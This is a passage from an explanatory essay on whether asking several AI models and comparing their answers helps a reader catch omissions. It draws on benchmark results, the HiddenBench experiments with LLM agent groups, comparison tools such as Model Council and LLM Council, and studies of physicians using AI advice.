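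The standard also has a problem, because its list of possible actions came from language models. Eight models, four of them from OpenAI, listed 17,278 options. A physician used two models to merge the duplicates, and physicians then checked that the remaining 4,249 were plausible. Specialists had earlier improved the recommendations attached to many of the cases, but the paper's description of how the list was made doesn't include a step where they added an action that no model had listed.

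If all eight models missed an action, it is probably not on the list, so leaving it out would not count as an omission. The benchmark therefore probably underestimates the omissions that models share. The models listed a median of 179 options per case, good and bad, and a model asked for that many will include some that it would leave out of ordinary advice. This should shrink the gaps in the list, but we can't tell from the published scores by how much.

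### Difference or quality?

Researchers disagree about whether a mixed panel of models is better than one strong model. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024) describes a system where several models propose answers and another merges them. It reports that the model WizardLM was excellent at proposing answers but poor at merging them, so a model can be useful on a panel without being a good final reviewer.

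*Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025) tested whether the proposals need to come from different models by instead merging several answers from one strong model. On single tasks, merging repeated answers from the best model for the task beat mixed panels by an average of 3.8%. Mixed panels did best when their members were about equally good and differed from one another. Mixing models gave only a small advantage even on a test that combined general knowledge, code and mathematics, with a different model strongest at each.

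Those were older models, but later results are broadly similar. In the council study from September 2026, merging the answers of three companies' models barely improved on the best of the three alone. In NOHARM, a team of leading models improved on the best single model only when the final reviewer was a strong model.

These scores measure a merged answer, which a weak proposal can make worse. A weak answer can still help find omissions as long as it contains a point that the strong one lacks. Similarly, Littlewood and Miller showed that a software version that fails more often can still be the better one to pair with another if it fails in different cases.

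Suppose A misses 40 of 100 points, and the woman can add one more advisor. B is similar to A but stronger. It misses only 30 points, but 26 of them are among A's 40, so it reveals 14 of A's omissions. The correlation between their omissions is about 0.6, as in the council study. C is weaker than A and misses 50 points, but its omissions are independent of A's, so it misses 20 of A's 40 and reveals the other 20. Because C is weaker, it also gives her more false or irrelevant points. The first row of the table is for asking A again, using the earlier assumption that this reveals 6 points.

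| Second advisor | A's omissions revealed | False alarms | New points to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A again | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| B, stronger but similar | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| C, weaker but different | 20 | 30 | 50 |

With C, the two advisors together cover 80 of the 100 points, compared with 74 with B. She has to check 30 more points to find 6 more real ones, or five checks for each. The extra checking is worthwhile if missing one of the six could lose her the green card and each check takes a minute on a government website, but not if the six are about furniture and each check needs a lawyer.

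C helps in this example only because its omissions differ so much from A's. If they were correlated with A's as strongly as B's are, C would miss about 35 of the 40 items A missed and reveal 5, fewer than A would reveal by answering again. A weak advisor that omits the same things as a strong one adds little except false alarms.

### More advisors or more varied advisors?

Five different models will usually reveal more omissions than one model asked once, but one model asked five times might too. A test of whether variety helps must therefore compare equal numbers of answers. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* compared repeated answers from one model with answers from different models, and NOHARM matched its teams by size and final reviewer. The council study had no such control, so we don't know whether asking one model two more times would have revealed as many of its omissions as the other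 two models did.

The best choice can depend on whether the reader wants to limit the number of answers, the money spent or the time spent reading. In the example, a single answer from B would reveal 14 of A's omissions, while three more answers from A would reveal 10.5 on average. B would therefore be worth using even at three times the price per answer.

C loses its advantage over B once we account for the woman's time. If she can check only 20 points, she can check all of B's and find 14 real omissions. Twenty points picked at random from C's 50 would include only 8, and she would have to check 35 to find 14. C is better only if she has time for most of its list or can tell at a glance which points are serious.

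Variety also helps less when most omissions happen by chance. If 30 of A's 40 missing points, instead of 12, each had an even chance of appearing in a new answer, asking A again would reveal 15 on average, more than B does. She can get some idea of whether this is the case by asking A two or three times before trying another advisor. If each answer brings up relevant new points, it is still useful to ask A again. If the third answer repeats the first two, another is unlikely to help, and she should change the sources, the role or the model.

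## What readers and summarizing models do with the differences

In the Lisbon example, only advisor B of the three advisors warned the woman about her green card. That warning may still not affect her decision. A synthesizer that merges the three answers may leave it out. If the advisors discuss Lisbon with one another before reporting to her, they may focus on rents and schools and never return to the green card. She may also read the warning and do nothing about it.

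These losses add up. In the council study, the other two models covered 34 of every 100 points that one model missed. About 22 of those 34 reached the two-stage merged answer, because merging lost half of the points that only one model had raised. If a reader then acted on 70% of the points she read (an invented figure), she would make up for about 15 of the 100 omissions.

### What the comparison tools show

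In February 2026, Perplexity launched Model Council, which sends one question to three models at once. AiNews' *Perplexity Launches “Model Council” to Cross-Validate AI Answers Across Top Models* lists Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 among the models at launch. A synthesizer reviews the answers, resolves conflicts where it can, and writes one combined answer that shows where the models agree and differ. Perplexity suggests using it for major decisions such as career moves, which would include the Lisbon question.

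*Perplexity Model Council*, a guide by the consultancy Gend, describes a table that also lists what each model "uniquely contributes". That list is the most useful part of the table for finding omissions. It would include B's warning about the green card, but also C's advice about pets and A's mention of an exam that doesn't exist.

The feature can also help with the question of which AI to trust for a given task, which is how CIOL's *Perplexity’s Model Council aims to fix the model choice problem* presents it. Someone who used it that way might decide that A gave the best answer and pay little attention to B's.

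AiNews says users can move faster and with more confidence when the models agree, and should investigate when they don't. This is reasonable advice about contradictions, but models that agree may all have left out the same fact, such as the citizenship rule.

AiNews repeats Perplexity's argument that every model has blind spots, but reports no test of how many the feature reveals. Perplexity could run such a test with the expert lists in its own DRACO benchmark.

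LLM Council, a free program that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in November 2025, shows more of the original material. Each model first answers separately, and the user can read every answer in its own tab. The models then rank one another's answers with the model names removed, and a "chairman" model writes a final answer. Karpathy presented the program as a weekend project, not as a tested method.

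The tabs preserve every point that only one model raised, but the user has to find those points herself. The rankings could make the chairman discount such a point, because each model ranks whole answers. If B wrote badly about rents and schools, the others might rank its answer last, and the chairman might then give less weight to B's warning, even though it was the one that mattered.

### How discussion loses a point that one member holds

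In LLM Council, the models write their answers before they see anyone else's. Research on human groups suggests that this order matters. In 1985, the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus published an experiment in which small groups of students chose between candidates for student president. Each student knew some facts that the whole group knew and some that the others didn't. The facts known to everyone favoured the wrong candidate, and the group could identify the best one only by pooling the rest. Psychologists call this a hidden profile.

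Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, give an example with four people who must choose where to take shelter. Everyone knows that West City has hotels with supplies and that East Town has volunteers. They also know that the school on North Hill lacks privacy and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to it. North Hill therefore looks like the worst choice. But each person also knows one more fact:

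- The river is just below the bridge to West City.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town.
- A massive fire is blocking the truck.

Together, these four facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves North Hill, but none would be enough by itself. The same can happen with advice. Suppose A mentions that the employer wants the woman to be in Lisbon within two weeks, and B says she must apply for a re-entry permit before she leaves. Neither point sounds alarming alone, but together they mean she has to act at once or ask for a later start date.

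Li and colleagues gave three tasks of this kind to groups of people and to groups of AI agents running GPT-4.1. The table shows how often they chose correctly.

| | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

Discussion closed about 54% of the gap between the first and last columns for people, and 31% for GPT-4.1. But both still did much worse than they would have if they had been given all the facts.

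### Hidden profiles for language models

Li and colleagues then built a benchmark of 65 such tasks, called HiddenBench. They wrote three of the tasks, adapted five from studies of people and selected the other 57 from 200 that GPT-4.1 generated. They kept the generated tasks that GPT-4.1 usually solved when given all the facts and usually failed when given only one agent's share. They based this selection on answers from before any discussion, so they didn't choose tasks because discussion had failed on them.

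The tests covered 15 models, mostly in groups of four agents running the same model. After discussion, the groups were right 30.1% of the time on average, while single agents with all the facts were right 80.7% of the time. Results varied widely between models, with Gemini 2.5 Pro reaching 67.1% after discussion and GPT-5-Nano gaining nothing from it. Larger models and models that reasoned better alone didn't reliably do better in groups. Newer models might do better, since all 15 are now at least a year old.

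In the transcripts, agents in weaker groups agreed on the apparent favourite before the missing facts came out, which may be what went wrong. In the best groups, an agent would remark that a point was new to it and ask what else the others knew.

Longer discussion did not reliably improve accuracy. On the original three tasks, GPT-4.1 groups were right 10.8% of the time after 5 rounds of discussion, 23.3% after 15 and 13.3% after 20. The drop between 15 and 20 rounds may be chance, since the margins of error are wide. Warning the agents that they might hold different facts raised accuracy to 36.7%, and telling them to share everything raised it to 46.7%.

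Instructing one of the four agents to argue against the others raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2% but reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%. Telling one advisor to play devil's advocate therefore won't necessarily bring out more of what the others know.

Larger groups tended to gain less from discussion. Accuracy rose by 35 percentage points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven. Li and colleagues conclude that the problem gets worse as groups grow. That trend is plausible but not well established, because they used only five to seven tasks for each group size except groups of four, and groups of six gained more than groups of five.

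### Why the answers should come before the exchange

Li and colleagues next changed how the agents communicated on 18 of the tasks, to find out whether the agents were failing to share facts or failing to use them.

| How the agents communicated | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| A "secretary" summarized each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Two rounds of sharing facts and doubts, then a vote | 80.0% | 72.7% |
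| Every agent revealed all its facts first | 92.6% | 98.2% |

The last row shows that the agents could use the facts once they had them, so most of the failure came from not sharing them. A secretary helped less, especially with GPT-4.1, because it could summarize only what the agents had already said. A synthesizer that summarizes a discussion among advisors has the same limit.

In the third row, each agent gave one or two facts per round and one reason why the current favourite might be wrong. Nobody told the agents that their information differed. The woman could do something similar by asking each advisor for the best reason not to follow its recommendation.

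The gains in the table are probably larger than they would be on the whole benchmark. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored only 17.3% in ordinary discussion on these 18 tasks, but 55.0% on all 65, even though Li and colleagues picked 15 of the 18 at random. Still, 98.2% is also far above 55.0%. *Consilience* argues that existing methods for groups of AI agents work well when the agents share most of the information, but only partly solve the problem when they don't.

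These results support collecting every advisor's answer before any of them sees another's. Each point is then recorded before the other advisors can steer the conversation away from it. The agents that revealed everything first then discussed it, so discussion isn't harmful in itself. Once the woman has all three answers, she can show A and C what B wrote.

The comparison with advice has limits because each agent in the experiment had a short list of facts and could reveal them all. An advisor can't list everything it learned in training, so even its first answer leaves things out. Asking advisors separately keeps B's warning from getting lost in a discussion, but it can't recover a point that B never wrote down.

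### Physicians with an AI advisor

Even a point that survives merging and discussion does nothing if the reader doesn't use it. The team behind the NOHARM medical benchmark studied this directly. Wu and colleagues recruited 101 generalist physicians in the United States and asked each of them to write a plan for six cases. Every physician did two cases under each of three conditions:

- Conventional Resources allowed internet searches and medical references, but no AI.
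- AI-assisted provided a chat with GPT-5.4.
- Any Resource allowed anything the physician chose, including commercial AI tools.

Each physician worked under all three conditions, so differences in skill between physicians can't easily explain the results. The order of the conditions varied between physicians. An AI grader marked the 606 plans against the specialists' ratings of possible actions. The score falls when a plan omits an appropriate action or includes an inappropriate one, with severe errors counting most.

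Plans scored modestly higher in both conditions that allowed AI than in the one that didn't. The difference was larger between physicians who actually used AI and those who didn't, but that comparison is weaker evidence because a physician's skill or the difficulty of the case may have affected who used it. Physicians with AI help still scored lower than leading models did alone.

Many physicians used the assistant very little. Only 72 of the 101 appear in the records of chats with GPT-5.4, which suggests that the other 29 never wrote to it. The 72 sent an average of 1.8 messages per case, and those who sent more messages didn't tend to score higher.

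The physicians also left many appropriate actions from the chats out of their plans. Wu and colleagues estimated that if the physicians had added every recommendation GPT-5.4 gave them, the combined plans would have scored higher than both the physicians' own plans and GPT-5.4's advice. So the physicians had contributed useful actions that were missing from GPT-5.4's advice.

This estimate is probably too favorable to the AI. The study penalizes bad advice only if it matches an action on the specialists' list, so a pointless suggestion that isn't on the list carries no penalty. In a real clinic, someone would have to read that suggestion and perhaps pay for a test. The grader also often counted an action as missing if the plan only implied it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, and some physicians may have agreed with these suggestions but not thought they needed to write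 them down.

The study tested one AI advisor at a time in the assisted condition, so it doesn't show whether a panel would have helped. It does bear on the last premise of the argument for a panel, that the reader recognises an important point and uses it. If trained physicians often pass over good suggestions in their own field, the woman in Chicago may well pass over one about immigration law. But she has more at stake than a physician writing about a case in a study, so she might read more carefully.

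### Why she shouldn't accept every suggestion

Readers have reason not to follow every suggestion an advisor makes. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarizes a trial in which 44 physicians worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). All had completed a 20-hour course on using AI. For one of the two groups, the researchers planted clinically significant errors in ChatGPT's suggestions. About 70% of the physicians consulted it, and those who saw the flawed version scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

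The NOHARM physicians left out good suggestions, while the physicians in this trial were influenced by bad ones. A display that makes people accept more of what they read could therefore reduce the first mistake but increase the second. To be useful, it has to help readers tell good suggestions from bad ones.

If one advisor on a panel makes a mistake and a second doesn't, their disagreement might give the physician a reason to check. Neither study tested this. But if the second advisor leaves out a good suggestion that the first one made, the reader might doubt the suggestion.

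### Four ways to display the answers

The woman could read the three full answers, a merged answer or a list of differences. She could also ask follow-up questions of the advisors that left out B's warning. Each choice affects the warning differently.

| Display | What she sees of B's warning | How she could still lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Full answers | B's own words, with the reasons B gave | She stops reading too soon, or doesn't notice that A and C left it out |
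| Merged answer | The warning, if the synthesizer kept it | The synthesizer drops it or reduces it to a vague phrase |
| List of differences | A separate row, with A and C marked silent | It sits among padding and inventions |
| List with follow-up questions | The row, with replies from A and C | A or C wrongly dismisses it, or both accept everything she asks about |

Giving the reader every answer in full preserves all the differences but takes the most time. Three 700-word answers take about nine minutes to read, mostly spent on points that all three make, and the reader has to compare them from memory. This is manageable with three advisors, but ten answers would take half an hour, and she would probably start to skim.

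A merged answer is the quickest to read, and it may be the easiest to act on because it puts B's warning next to the advice about when to leave. But even if the synthesizer keeps the warning, the reader may not learn that A and C didn't mention it. Knowing this would give her a reason to check the warning and to suspect that A and C planned her move without considering her immigration status.

A list of differences shows a reader directly what some advisors included and others left out, and lets her skip what they all agree on. But a model making the list can lose points just as one synthesizing the answers can, for instance by putting two different points in one row. Each row should therefore link to the sentence in the original answer, so that the reader can see what the advisor actually wrote. Sorting the list by how much harm ignoring each point would do makes more sense than sorting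 by how many advisors made it, which would put a warning from only one advisor near the bottom.

Follow-up questions show how A and C respond to B's warning, which the other displays don't. Each row she asks about takes more time, so she might ask only about points that could change her decision. She should still collect the original answers first, because the follow-up questions reveal to the advisors what she is worried about.

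The NOHARM results suggest that the woman could also benefit from marking each row "act", "check" or "ignore" before she makes up her mind. A physician who reads a chat and then writes a plan can forget a suggestion without ever deciding against it. If the woman marks every row, she might still ignore the warning about the green card, but she would have to do so deliberately. The study didn't test this, so it is a guess based on how the physicians behaved.

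We don't know of any experiment that gave people several models' answers side by side and measured how many omitted points they recovered. The studies of merging measure what a model writes, HiddenBench measures what a group of agents chooses, and the physician study used only one assistant. A direct test would give people the same three answers in each of the four displays, with equal time to read them. Experts would list beforehand the points that should affect the decision. The researchers would count how many of those points people used, how many false points they accepted, and how often they acted on a point that only one advisor had raised.
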